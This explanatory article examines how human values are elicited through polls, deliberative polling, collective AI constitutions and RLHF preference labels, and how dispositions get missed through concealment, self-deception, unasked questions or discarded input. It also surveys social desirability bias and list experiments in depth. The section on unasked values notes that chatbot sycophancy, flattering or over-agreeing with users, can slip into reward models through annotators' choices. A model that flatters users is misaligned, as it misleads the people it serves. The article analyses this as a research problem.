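# Blind spots in the elicitation of human values

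## How human values are elicited and how one can be missed

Value elicitation means finding out what people care about, either by asking them or by recording what they choose. Governments do it before they set policy, and companies that build AI systems do it to decide how those systems should behave. Methods range from telephone polls to paying workers to pick the better of two chatbot answers. All of them have blind spots, meaning that some of what people want never reaches the results, perhaps because they hide it or because nobody thought to ask.

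### Four ways of finding out

A survey asks a sample of people a fixed set of questions, usually with a fixed set of answers to pick from, and reports the results as percentages. If researchers draw the sample well, about a thousand respondents can represent a whole country. However, the researchers choose the questions, and the respondents answer them without preparation. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes conventional polls as a record of "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". Stanford runs a rival kind of poll, but the underlying point is hard to dispute, because a person with one vote among millions has little reason to study pension policy before being polled.

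The alternative is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample on an issue, then send the same people balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, draw up questions and put them to competing experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original survey again. At South Korea's first such event, in August 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent. Stanford University interprets the second survey's results as what the public would conclude if it had the chance to learn about the issue and discuss it.

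In a collective constitution exercise, members of the public propose and vote on rules for a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language that developers use to train an AI system. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise that the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran in 2023 with 1,002 American adults. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed some statements and merged or reworded others to produce a constitution with lines such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

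Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses from an AI system, and a label for the response that someone preferred. Collecting these labels involves no questions about values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which an annotator sees the responses side by side and marks the better one, sometimes on a scale from slight to strong preference that developers then reduce to a win or loss. The labels are judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, even though they look like facts. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. AI models now also supply many such labels, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive asset.

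Preference datasets and constitutions both end up shaping a language model, by related routes. With a preference dataset, developers train a reward model: a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people would be likely to prefer. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

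Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, each response should win half the time. If A leads by one point, it should win about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. The developers then have the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and train the language model to write responses that score well. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A recorded win or loss doesn't include the annotator's reason for preferring A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the choice of who or what supplies the labels determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

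A constitution enters the process one step earlier. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, an AI model takes a principle and two responses and picks the response that fits the principle better. These picks replace human labels. Huang and colleagues used this method to train two models that differed only in their constitution, one from the public exercise and one that Anthropic had already published. Both models were still trained to be helpful using human feedback.

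### Values, preferences and dispositions

Suppose Ruth, an amateur novelist, shows her chapters to a chatbot. She believes that critics owe writers honesty. This is a value, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2026) describes values as drivers of the decisions that people make alone and together. Ruth also liked one set of comments on chapter three better than another. This is a preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats as a comparison that belongs to a particular person, in the form "Ruth prefers X to Y". Finally, Ruth likes to be flattered and tends to choose the warmer comments, whether or not she has earned the praise. This is a disposition, a stable tendency to want, favour or do something, and a person can have one without approving of it or being able to name it. Ruth's value and her disposition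 conflict, and any single preference of hers may be influenced by both.

People have long disputed how much a choice reveals about a preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to anything in the mind. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By Samuelson's definition, Ruth's click on the warmer comments establishes that she prefers them. If a preference is instead an evaluation in her mind, the click is only evidence of it, and she may have clicked because the warmer comments were shorter.

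Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, often fails to distinguish these ideas. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. They also found that 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, which they trace to the same economic tradition of inferring what people want from what they choose. In 91 per cent, no particular group was named whose values the system should follow. The paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was more explicit than most, stating that its method fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly the developers' own labellers and researchers.

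The exact percentages deserve some caution. The sample grew out of four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, which uses preferences as data, so a high count of preferences is unsurprising. The annotators also agreed on whether a paper defined values only 75 per cent of the time, against about 85 per cent across the whole questionnaire. Still, McKinlay and colleagues found a similar problem in a separate review of 172 papers, where definitions of value alignment were often shallow and sometimes missing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that the field should stop treating preferences as basic, whether as an account of what people value or as the standard for what a system should do. Whether or not that is right, a team that has not defined values will have trouble noticing when it has missed one.

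### Five ways to miss a disposition

Ruth may lie. Suppose an interviewer asks whether she likes a chatbot to flatter her writing. She knows that she does, but says no because the truth sounds vain. Her disposition is concealed, meaning that she is aware of it but gives a different answer, or none, because of who might find out. The sign of concealment is that her answer would change if she were certain nobody could trace it to her. Methods that protect the respondent can therefore work, such as anonymity and list experiments, in which people report how many items on a list apply to them but never which ones.

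Now suppose that Ruth says no and means it. She thinks of herself as someone who wants the hard truth, and has never noticed that she closes the window when she gets it. Her disposition is unacknowledged, meaning that she does not know of it or will not admit it to herself. Anonymity would not help, since she would write the same answer in her diary. Evidence that does not depend on her opinion of herself could help, such as a record of which comments she saved or deleted, or an implicit measure, a test that infers an attitude from speed or errors on a task. Concealed and unacknowledged dispositions are both disavowed, and an interviewer who hears only the word "no" cannot tell them apart.

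A value can also be missed because the subject never comes up. A survey on AI might cover privacy, accuracy and jobs but leave out tone of voice, though Ruth would have answered a question about it truthfully and at length. Her liking for flattery is then an unasked value, something a person cares about that no question, option or comparison in the procedure touches. It counts as unasked if she would volunteer it when given an opening. Open questions can provide that opening, as can adaptive interviews, in which each question builds on the last answer. In AI training, Lambert notes that sycophancy, the habit of over-agreeing with users or flattering them, often lies outside the criteria that developers think to give annotators. The taste for flattery is not entirely unasked there, because if two responses differ in how much they flatter, it can still influence the annotators' choices and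 be mistaken for a judgement of quality.

The hardest case to classify is a person who has no settled view to elicit. Ruth enjoys compliments, but she has never considered whether a chatbot ought to pay them. On Monday, after a bad day at work, she rates a gushing reply 85 out of 100. On Friday, just after reading a blunt and useful letter from an agent, she gives the same reply 40. Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude if the person had no view before being asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several political issues, many people's answers bore little relation to those they had given months earlier. It also reports that an annotator in a modern dataset of chatbot ratings scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

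A person's ratings can be inconsistent and still informative. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One annotator gave a chatbot's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 points one time and 54 another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which impression the annotator had that day. Such ratings reveal something about which considerations matter to a person, but not how the person will weigh them next time.

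An unsettled view is easy to mistake for an unacknowledged disposition, because the person's own report is a poor guide to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that have exactly one resolution, which reflection or observation would uncover, from gaps that could resolve in several ways, where nothing about the person yet settles which. If Ruth's saved comments lean towards praise month after month, she had a disposition to discover, but if her choices swing with the wording and the day of the week, she probably did not.

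If Ruth has no view on a question, better wording will not recover one. Organisers can help her form a view, as a deliberative poll does, or ask her more than once and give less weight to answers that change. But helping her also influences the view she forms. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them, so a chatbot that had praised Ruth every day for a year might have created the preference that its makers then measured.

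Ruth's disposition can also be lost after she states it. Suppose she logs on to Polis and types "The AI should make me feel good about my work". A moderator might remove the statement as irrelevant, an editor might merge it into a line about respect, or it might win too few votes. Her disposition is then discarded, meaning that she voiced it but the organisers' handling removed it or changed it past recognition. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they often had to make such decisions. For instance, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because no change to a constitution would enable the model to do so, and they left out statements that fell below a threshold of agreement across opinion groups. Many discards are sensible, such as those of duplicate or nonsensical statements. Organisers, rather than respondents, can remedy the problem by publishing what they cut, as this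 team did with its anonymised input data, or by keeping every statement and weighting it by its support, an option that Huang and colleagues mention but did not take.

One person can fall into several of these gaps at once. Ruth might be only partly aware that she craves praise, hide the part she is aware of, and take a survey that never asks about it. Adding a question about praise would close one gap but could open another, because Ruth might conceal her answer. A remedy for one gap can also make another worse. A weekend of group discussion may help people who have no view yet, but make it harder for Ruth to admit her craving in front of strangers.

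## Hiding an answer from others: social desirability bias

Since at least the 1950s, survey researchers have worried about people like Ruth, who likes flattery but tells an interviewer she doesn't, because the truth sounds vain. This is usually called social desirability bias, where people give the answer they think others will approve of. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) uses the broader term sensitivity bias, because some people misreport to avoid prison rather than to win approval. The term covers any gap between true and reported rates that comes from a question's sensitivity.

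### What makes an answer sensitive

The formal definition starts with a yes-or-no trait. Let D* be 1 if a person has the trait and 0 if not, and let D be the person's answer to a direct question, one that asks openly about the trait. The average of D* over everybody is the true rate, π*. The average of D over everybody who answers is the reported rate, π. Sensitivity bias is the difference between them:

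δ = π − π*

If 40 per cent of a chatbot's users like flattery and only 25 per cent admit it, the bias is −15 percentage points. A negative number means underreporting and a positive one means overreporting. The definition assumes that each person has a single true value to misreport, so it doesn't apply to someone with no settled view.

Social desirability bias can be small even when most people with a trait lie about it. When people underreport a trait, the bias equals the true rate multiplied by the share of people with the trait who deny it. In Uganda, 85 per cent of businesses that evaded tax denied it when researchers asked, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review by Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025). If only one business in twenty evaded tax, the same rate of denial would lower the reported rate by about four percentage points.

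Blair and colleagues argue that sensitivity bias requires four conditions. Respondents must have an audience in mind, such as the interviewer, a spouse in the next room, the police or themselves. They must believe that this audience can learn their answer, at least roughly, and that it prefers a particular answer. They must also expect some harm from giving a different answer, such as embarrassment, financial loss or physical danger. If any of these conditions is missing, a direct question should be free of the bias.

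A survey might ask white Americans whether they would be upset if a black family moved in next door. Most respondents will assume that their audience, the interviewer, wants to hear "no", and anyone who says "yes" risks looking like a bigot. Respondents may also be their own audience, if a "yes" would spoil their picture of themselves. This suggests that surveys understate prejudice, but when Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments, they were surprised to find almost no underreporting on average. They point out that people hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others.

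A Russian who is asked about voting for Vladimir Putin has far more reason to worry about the state's reaction than the interviewer's, and can't be sure that officials won't see the answer. Propaganda has made clear which answer the state prefers, and giving the wrong one could lead to harassment or prison. Respondents may therefore claim support that they don't feel, which biases estimates of Putin's support upwards.

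A promise of anonymity removes the second condition, but only for respondents who believe it. Many have their own ideas about who will hear their answers. The Afrobarometer, a face-to-face survey in several dozen African countries, ends with a question about who respondents think sent the interviewer. Blair and colleagues report that answers include the government, a political party, a university and God, and that the share of respondents naming the government differs greatly between countries.

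There is some direct evidence that such conditions work together. *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* tested a simpler theory, in which bias occurs only when respondents strongly want approval, some answers seem clearly more acceptable than others, and respondents lack privacy. These three conditions combined predicted what respondents said about their attitudes to foreigners.

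### Deceiving others, deceiving oneself and forgetting

In 1984 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus distinguished two habits that make people look better than they are. Impression management is a deliberate effort to look good to others, and it produces concealed dispositions. Self-deception is a sincerely held but inflated view of oneself, and it produces unacknowledged ones. Paulhus's questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has separate items for each. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives "I am a completely rational person" as an example for self-deception and "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" for impression management. A person who firmly agrees with the first is probably self-deceived, and one who firmly denies the second is probably managing an impression.

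Blair and colleagues hold that people can be their own audience, so they count self-deception as a source of sensitivity bias, even though anonymity does not reduce it.

False answers can also come from forgetting, which is not sensitivity bias. Someone who stayed at home on election day but half remembers voting two years earlier may say they voted without trying to hide anything. The direction of the mistakes can help separate the two. If people were just careless, honest taxpayers would confess to evasion about as readily as evaders denied it. Bursztyn and colleagues found that when researchers check individual answers against records, false denials of bad behaviour far outnumber false confessions, and the pattern reverses for good behaviour. The test isn't perfect, because habitual voters who forget that they missed an election will also err in the flattering direction.

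Distinguishing lying from self-deception is harder, and experiments with money offer one approach. *Moral hypocrisy* reports four studies with 320 participants, some of whom could let an apparently fair coin decide how much they and another person would earn. Those participants were willing to use the coin only if they could fudge the result. People who sincerely believed they were being fair would not have needed to fudge it, so these participants seem to have known what they were doing. However, fudging a coin toss is unusually conscious, and a lifelong belief that one welcomes criticism may work differently.

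### Checking answers against records

Drug use and voting are two of the few topics on which researchers can compare what people say with what they did. Blair and colleagues cite a 2007 review in which 30 to 70 per cent of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. The evidence on voting is much more extensive, but also much more disputed.

In the 1952 American National Election Study, 74 per cent of respondents said that they had voted, while the official turnout was 63 per cent. Lying may not explain the whole gap. The survey may have reached too many voters, since people who bother to vote may also be more willing to answer surveys. Some respondents may have misremembered. An interview about politics before the election may also have prompted a few people to vote who otherwise wouldn't have.

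Jackman and Spahn (2018), in *Why Does the American National Election Study Overestimate Voter Turnout?*, used voter files to separate the causes of error in the face-to-face part of the 2012 survey, which overestimated turnout by at least 13 points. They attributed six points to overreporting, four to nonresponse and three to the survey increasing turnout among its respondents. By this estimate, false claims of voting explained a little under half of the gap, and some of those claims could be due to forgetting. *Bias in Self-reported Voting and How it Distorts Turnout Models* (2019) also found that nonresponse and overreporting both contributed significantly to the overestimate in Denmark.

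The size of the American gap between reported and official turnout depends on who counts as a potential voter. *Voter Turnout and the National Election Studies* (Burden, 2000) reported that the gap had more than doubled since 1952, to 24 points. *On the Over-Report Bias of the National Election Study Turnout Rate* (McDonald, 2003) compared turnout in the survey with turnout in the population it actually samples and found no such growth.

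Researchers disagree most sharply about the voting records used to check survey answers. In 2016, 76 per cent of respondents said that they had voted, but the actual rate was 58.8 per cent. Enamorado and Imai (2020), in *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records*, matched respondents to a national file of more than 180 million registered voters and concluded that overreporting caused over 90 per cent of the gap. Berent, Krosnick and Lupia (2011), in *The Quality of Government Records and "Over‐estimation" of Registration and Turnout*, had checked the 2008 survey and concluded that people report their own voting more accurately than researchers believed. They blamed errors in matching, which can make an honest answer look false when, for example, a voter has moved house and the search fails to find the right record.

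This objection has some force against the 90 per cent figure. Enamorado and Imai classed about 1,390 respondents as nonvoters, but only 290 of them matched a registration record that showed no vote. The rest matched no record at all. However, the matching put turnout among respondents at 59.8 per cent, close to the official figure, and this estimate should have been lower if the matching had missed many voters. A sample with too many voters could still hide those misses, and Jackman and Spahn found that the 2012 sample did have too many.

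The 290 are better evidence because a failed match can't explain their answers, although a match to the wrong person could. About 31 per cent of them said they had voted. In a larger online survey that Enamorado and Imai checked the same way, the figure was 44 per cent. False claims of voting are therefore common among nonvoters, whatever share of the gap they explain.

The people making those claims may be hiding something, or they may have forgotten. Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012), in *Validation*, checked several kinds of answer and found misreporting only on items where one answer is more socially desirable, which forgetting alone would not explain. A Norwegian experiment in 2019 tested the effect of an audience more directly by randomly assigning people to a telephone interview or a web survey. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the rate of false claims to have voted was 4.2 per cent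 by phone and 2.8 per cent on the web. The live listener seems to have added 1.4 percentage points. The remaining 2.8 could come from poor memory, self-image or distrust of the web survey.

Voting is one of the easiest behaviours to check, because it happens on a known day and officials record it. Most values, such as whether a person likes flattery, have no such record, so researchers have to estimate the bias without knowing the true answers.

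### The bogus pipeline

In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall published a method for making lying seem pointless, called the bogus pipeline. The experimenter connects participants to an impressive-looking machine, falsely claims that it can detect their true attitudes, and then asks the questions. Participants who believe the claim expect that lying would add the embarrassment of being caught to any embarrassment about their true attitudes.

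*Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found that the bogus pipeline procedure reliably shifted answers as one would expect if people were giving fewer socially desirable ones. *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity...* (Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley) found that more people described themselves as frequent smokers when they thought a machine could tell if they lied.

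These shifts suggest that people were lying to others and not to themselves, because someone who sincerely believes a false answer has no reason to change it when faced with a lie detector. This is hard to doubt in the case of smoking, since frequent smokers know that they smoke.

Results for attitudes are harder to interpret. The effect was larger in studies that told participants to guess what the machine would show. Guessing may make it easier to confess, because participants can attribute an unpleasant answer to the machine. It may also lead them to report what they imagine the machine would find in someone like them, whether or not it is true. The procedure also cannot measure self-deception by elimination, because a participant whose answer stays the same may be self-deceived, honest or unconvinced by the equipment.

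The method also depends on deceiving participants. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021) consider this at odds with the American Psychological Association's ethics code (*Are social desirability scales desirable?*).

### Scales meant to catch liars

A cheaper approach is to add a social desirability scale, such as Paulhus's inventory, to the survey. Its items describe admirable but rare behaviour, like never gossiping or always obeying the law. Researchers assume that anyone who claims many such virtues is exaggerating, and they adjust or discount that person's other answers.

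Some people really don't gossip, so a high score on an impression management scale could come from a liar or from someone who behaves unusually well, and the scale alone can't separate them. Zettler and colleagues (2015), in *Dishonest responding or true virtue?*, gave people such a scale and then an anonymous task in which they could cheat for money. Those with low scores cheated more, so discounting the high scorers in that setting would have meant trusting the more dishonest participants.

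Lanz and colleagues examined the same question with more data, from 41 samples totaling 8,980 people who had filled in a social desirability scale and played games involving money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. They expected a negative correlation between score and generosity if high scorers are faking, because fakers should be less generous than they claim. If high scorers are virtuous, the correlation should be positive. It was 0.04, which is practically zero. The correlation was 0.02 with real money at stake and 0.07 in hypothetical games, a difference that may reflect a little faking when generosity costs nothing.

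The near-zero result doesn't refute Zettler and colleagues, because a person can obey every law and still keep the money. Lanz and colleagues think that the scales measure a mixture of exaggeration and real traits, and advise against using them. Paulhus's own lab concedes much of this in *Socially Desirable Responding*, which describes the confusion of style with content as unsolved. It says the group has turned to a more objective overclaiming technique, in which people rate their familiarity with a list of things, some of which do not exist.

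### Hidden opinions and mistaken guesses

When enough people hide the same opinion, everyone else gets a false picture of the public. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when social or political pressure leads people to profess preferences they do not hold. Blair and colleagues found that, across 21 comparisons in authoritarian countries, measured support for the regime averaged 14 points higher with direct questions than with list experiments. They also cite a Russian poll that put support for Putin at 89 per cent. Subtracting 14 points would still leave him a large majority, but results varied widely between studies, and the average may not apply to Russia.

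Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others do not. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that 87 per cent of a sample of young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, yet most underestimated how many of the other men agreed. Men who learned the true figure became more willing to help their wives look for work. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2023) used surveys in 60 countries and found that people around the world commonly misjudge what others think about women and work.

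Preference falsification can cause pluralistic ignorance, since people who hear only false statements of others' views will misjudge those views. In some accounts of the fall of the Berlin Wall, East Germans hid their hostility to the regime from one another until small protests in Leipzig showed them that others shared it. Pluralistic ignorance can also arise without anyone lying, if the subject never comes up among neighbours.

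A mistaken belief about what others want can also lead people to hide their own views. A man who wrongly believes that his neighbours oppose working wives has a reason to hide his support from them, because the third of the four conditions requires only a belief about what the audience prefers. He might tell the truth in a private survey but stay silent at a village meeting. If he were asked in a survey what people in his area want, he would sincerely give the wrong answer.

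Researchers can check whether such guesses are about others' real opinions or only about what others would admit to. They ask some participants how many others "would say that they agree" with a policy, and ask different participants how many "would truly agree". Bursztyn and colleagues report that the answers hardly differed in two studies, so the participants apparently did not suspect that others were hiding their views.

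## List experiments and other indirect questions

Unlike the bogus pipeline, which makes lying risky, indirect questions make honesty safe, because each person's answer reveals little or nothing about them individually. Researchers can still estimate how common a trait is in the group, since they know how the method disguises the answers. One of the four conditions for sensitivity bias is that respondents think an audience can learn their answer to the sensitive question, and indirect questions remove their reason to think so.

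### How a list experiment works

Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the list experiment in her 1984 dissertation, and it is now political scientists' favourite way of asking sensitive questions indirectly. Suppose researchers want to know how many people like chatbots to flatter them. They write a short list of ordinary statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a meal", and randomly split respondents into two groups. The control group sees only these statements, while the treatment group also sees "I like it when a chatbot flatters me". Everyone reports how many of the statements are true of them, but not which. If Ruth is in the treatment group and answers "three", nobody can tell whether flattery is one of the three.

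Because chance decides who sees which list, the ordinary statements should be true of both groups about equally often. Any difference between the average counts should therefore come from the added statement:

estimated share with the trait = average count in treatment group − average count in control group

Blair and colleagues illustrate this with a survey that followed Kenya's 2007 election. Interviewers read out four things that might have happened during the campaign, such as politicians putting up posters nearby, and asked how many had happened to the respondent. One treatment group also heard "You received money from a party or politician". Another heard a different fifth item, about having voted for a party or politician because of such money. This is how many people gave each answer:

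| Group | One item | Two items | Three items | Four items | Five items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 290 | 235 | 72 | 25 | – | 1.73 |
| "Received money" | 235 | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 | 1.93 |
| "Money influenced vote" | 215 | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 | 1.96 |

The 622 people in the control group counted an average of 1.73 items. The group that heard about receiving money averaged 1.93, which suggests that about 20 per cent of Kenyans had received some. The last group averaged 1.96, which suggests that money had influenced the votes of about 23 per cent.

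The people who voted for money can't outnumber those who received it, but each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about five points, so a three-point difference could easily be luck. The comparison with direct questions is more informative. The direct question and the list gave similar results for receiving money, but the list estimate was clearly higher for being influenced by it. Kenyans were apparently willing to admit that they had taken a politician's money but reluctant to admit that it had influenced their vote.

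### Two assumptions

Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, set out the two assumptions behind the subtraction. One is that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how many of the other items people count. Respondents can lie about the other items without violating this assumption, as long as they would give the same total for them on either list. The assumption can fail if people judge items against each other. In 1991, an American survey asked how many of several things made people angry or upset, including higher petrol taxes and million-dollar salaries for athletes. The treatment list added "a black family moving next door to you". Beside that item, an athlete's salary might seem too trivial to count, which would lower the total for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

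The other assumption is that people count the sensitive item truthfully. This is most likely to fail when the total would reveal their answer to it. In the 1991 survey, someone upset by all three ordinary items and by the black family would have to answer "four", which reveals that the family upsets him, so he might say "three" instead. This is a ceiling effect. A floor effect can occur if the ordinary items apply to almost nobody, because even a count of one then suggests that the sensitive item applies. Researchers try to prevent both effects by including one item true of most people, one true of very few, and two that rarely go together. In Kenya, 25 of the 622 people in the control group counted all four ordinary items, so about 4 per cent of the treatment groups probably could not have counted the sensitive item without revealing it.

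Some failures can be detected in the data. Anyone who truthfully counts all five items must also count the four ordinary ones, so the share of the treatment group answering "five" should be no higher than the share of the control group answering "four". The Kenyan survey passes this check, with under 2 per cent in each treatment group against 4 per cent in the control group. Blair and Imai developed a formal test that makes such comparisons at every count. Of the 166 list experiments for which Blair and colleagues had enough data, 160 passed it, although researchers may have been less likely to publish lists that failed.

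### The cost in precision

A list experiment is much less precise than a direct question with the same number of respondents. If researchers split N people equally between the two lists, the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is:

variance = [π*(1 − π*) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

Here π* is the true rate of the trait, V is the variance of the ordinary items' count, and C is the covariance between that count and the trait. Blair and colleagues take 2,000 respondents, a true rate of 50 per cent, and typical values from past studies of 0.75 for V and 0.025 for C. The bracket is then 0.25 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.35, and the standard error is about 4.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.1 for a direct question. Since precision grows only with the square root of the sample, a list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match a direct question with 2,000. Nearly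 all the noise comes from the V term, the 3 in the sum, which reflects how much people differ on the items that researchers aren't interested in.

A slightly biased direct question can come closer to the truth than an unbiased list. Blair and colleagues calculated that a list estimates a rate better when the direct question's bias exceeds about 5.5 percentage points with 1,000 respondents, or 4 points with 2,000. They judged that 98 of the 264 list experiments they analysed were too small to pass this threshold. Even with 2,000 respondents, a list experiment can reliably detect a difference between groups, such as older and younger users, only if it exceeds about 20 points.

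Better designs make list experiments more precise. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different ordinary items, and researchers add the sensitive item to one of them at random. This roughly halves the variance of the estimate, because everyone supplies information about the sensitive item. Choosing ordinary items that seldom apply to the same person can reduce the variance by a similar amount, because people's totals then vary less. Researchers can also ask a direct question and use the list only for people who don't admit to the trait. This reduced the variance by 12 to 50 per cent in published applications.

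### What the lists have found

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017, published or not. They kept the ones where researchers had expected misreporting and subtracted each list estimate from the matching direct estimate. A negative difference indicates underreporting, and a positive one indicates overreporting.

| Topic | Expected error | Average difference (points) | 95% interval | Studies |
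|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Underreporting | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voter turnout | Overreporting | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Prejudice over sexual orientation | Underreporting | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
| Positive views of sexual minorities | Overreporting | −2 | −19 to +14 | 5 |
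| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| All topics | Underreporting | −4 | −5 to −2 | 196 |
| All topics | Overreporting | +12 | +8 to +15 | 68 |

The effects vary widely around these averages. For a new study of support for an authoritarian regime, the model predicts a true bias between −14 and +42 points. Two other reviews found somewhat larger effects overall. Li and Van den Noortgate (2022), in *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique*, combined 246 comparisons from 54 studies and found that people were 8.9 percentage points more likely to report a sensitive item by list than when asked directly. Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, analysed 303 estimates and also found that lists helped on average,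 but the results varied too much for them to be confident that a new list would work.

The near-zero averages for prejudice have at least three possible explanations. People may be more open about their prejudices than researchers assume, at least on the questions asked so far. Respondents may not trust the list to protect them. Or some may be so anxious not to look prejudiced that they distort their counts in the opposite direction.

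Some evidence for the last explanation comes from Spain. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, asked 1,965 people how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards. The ordinary items included drug dealers and multi-millionaires, and the treatment list added immigrants. Among left-wing respondents, the longer list produced a lower average count, so the estimated share who disliked immigrants was an impossible minus 11 per cent. The researchers suspect that some left-wing respondents lowered their totals so that nobody could think they had counted immigrants. For example, someone who disliked both drug dealers and multi-millionaires might have answered "one", in case "two" looked suspicious.

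Among centrist and right-wing respondents in the same survey, the list estimate was about 8 points above the direct one. This largely offset the left-wing result in the full sample, where the list estimate was 12 per cent and the direct estimate 16 per cent. The left-wing result is significant only at the 90 per cent level, and the centrist and right-wing result is not significant. Still, an average difference near zero could hide underreporting by some people and exaggerated distancing by others.

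### Checking lists against the truth

All three reviews compare lists with direct questions, not with the truth. When a list gives a higher rate of some embarrassing behaviour, researchers usually assume that the list is more accurate, because they expect people to deny such things falsely but never admit them falsely. Careless answers can make this assumption fail. If respondents ignore a list of four ordinary items and pick a number from zero to four at random, they will average 2. On the longer list they pick from zero to five and average 2.5. The difference is 0.5, so half of these respondents appear to have the trait, whatever it is.

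In *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan tested for such errors after the 2017 elections in New Zealand and Britain. They put list experiments about not voting into a national survey in New Zealand and an online survey of Londoners, then checked official records to see which respondents had voted. The list estimate of nonvoting should be zero among voters and 100 per cent among nonvoters, so any deviation from these figures is an error.

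| Error | New Zealand, direct | New Zealand, list | London, direct | London, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters classed as nonvoters | 0.2% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| Nonvoters classed as voters | 29% | 39% | 27% | 43% |

The direct question had the expected problem, with more than a quarter of nonvoters claiming to have voted. The lists had even higher error rates among nonvoters, though the samples of nonvoters were small enough for this to be chance. The lists also misclassified over 7 per cent of voters, which greatly affected overall accuracy because voters made up 94 per cent of the New Zealand sample and 86 per cent of the London one. Overall, the lists were less accurate than the direct question by 7 points in New Zealand and 8 points in London.

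Without the individual records, Kuhn and Vivyan would have reached the opposite conclusion. Both lists passed the standard tests. Their estimates were also nearer to the official rate of nonvoting than those from the direct questions, because wrongly counting voters as nonvoters happened to push the total in the right direction. If 14 per cent of respondents had answered at random, this alone would have produced a false rate of 7 per cent among voters. For a rare trait, such errors could be larger than the true rate. With the same share of random answers, a trait that 2 per cent of people have would appear to affect almost 9 per cent.

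In London, about 12 per cent of respondents had rushed through the list and could not recall its first or last item. The list did much worse for them than for everyone else, but even among the more careful respondents it was no more accurate than the direct question. Kuhn and Vivyan point out that not voting is only moderately embarrassing. A list could be more accurate than a direct question on a more sensitive subject, where more people would lie if asked directly.

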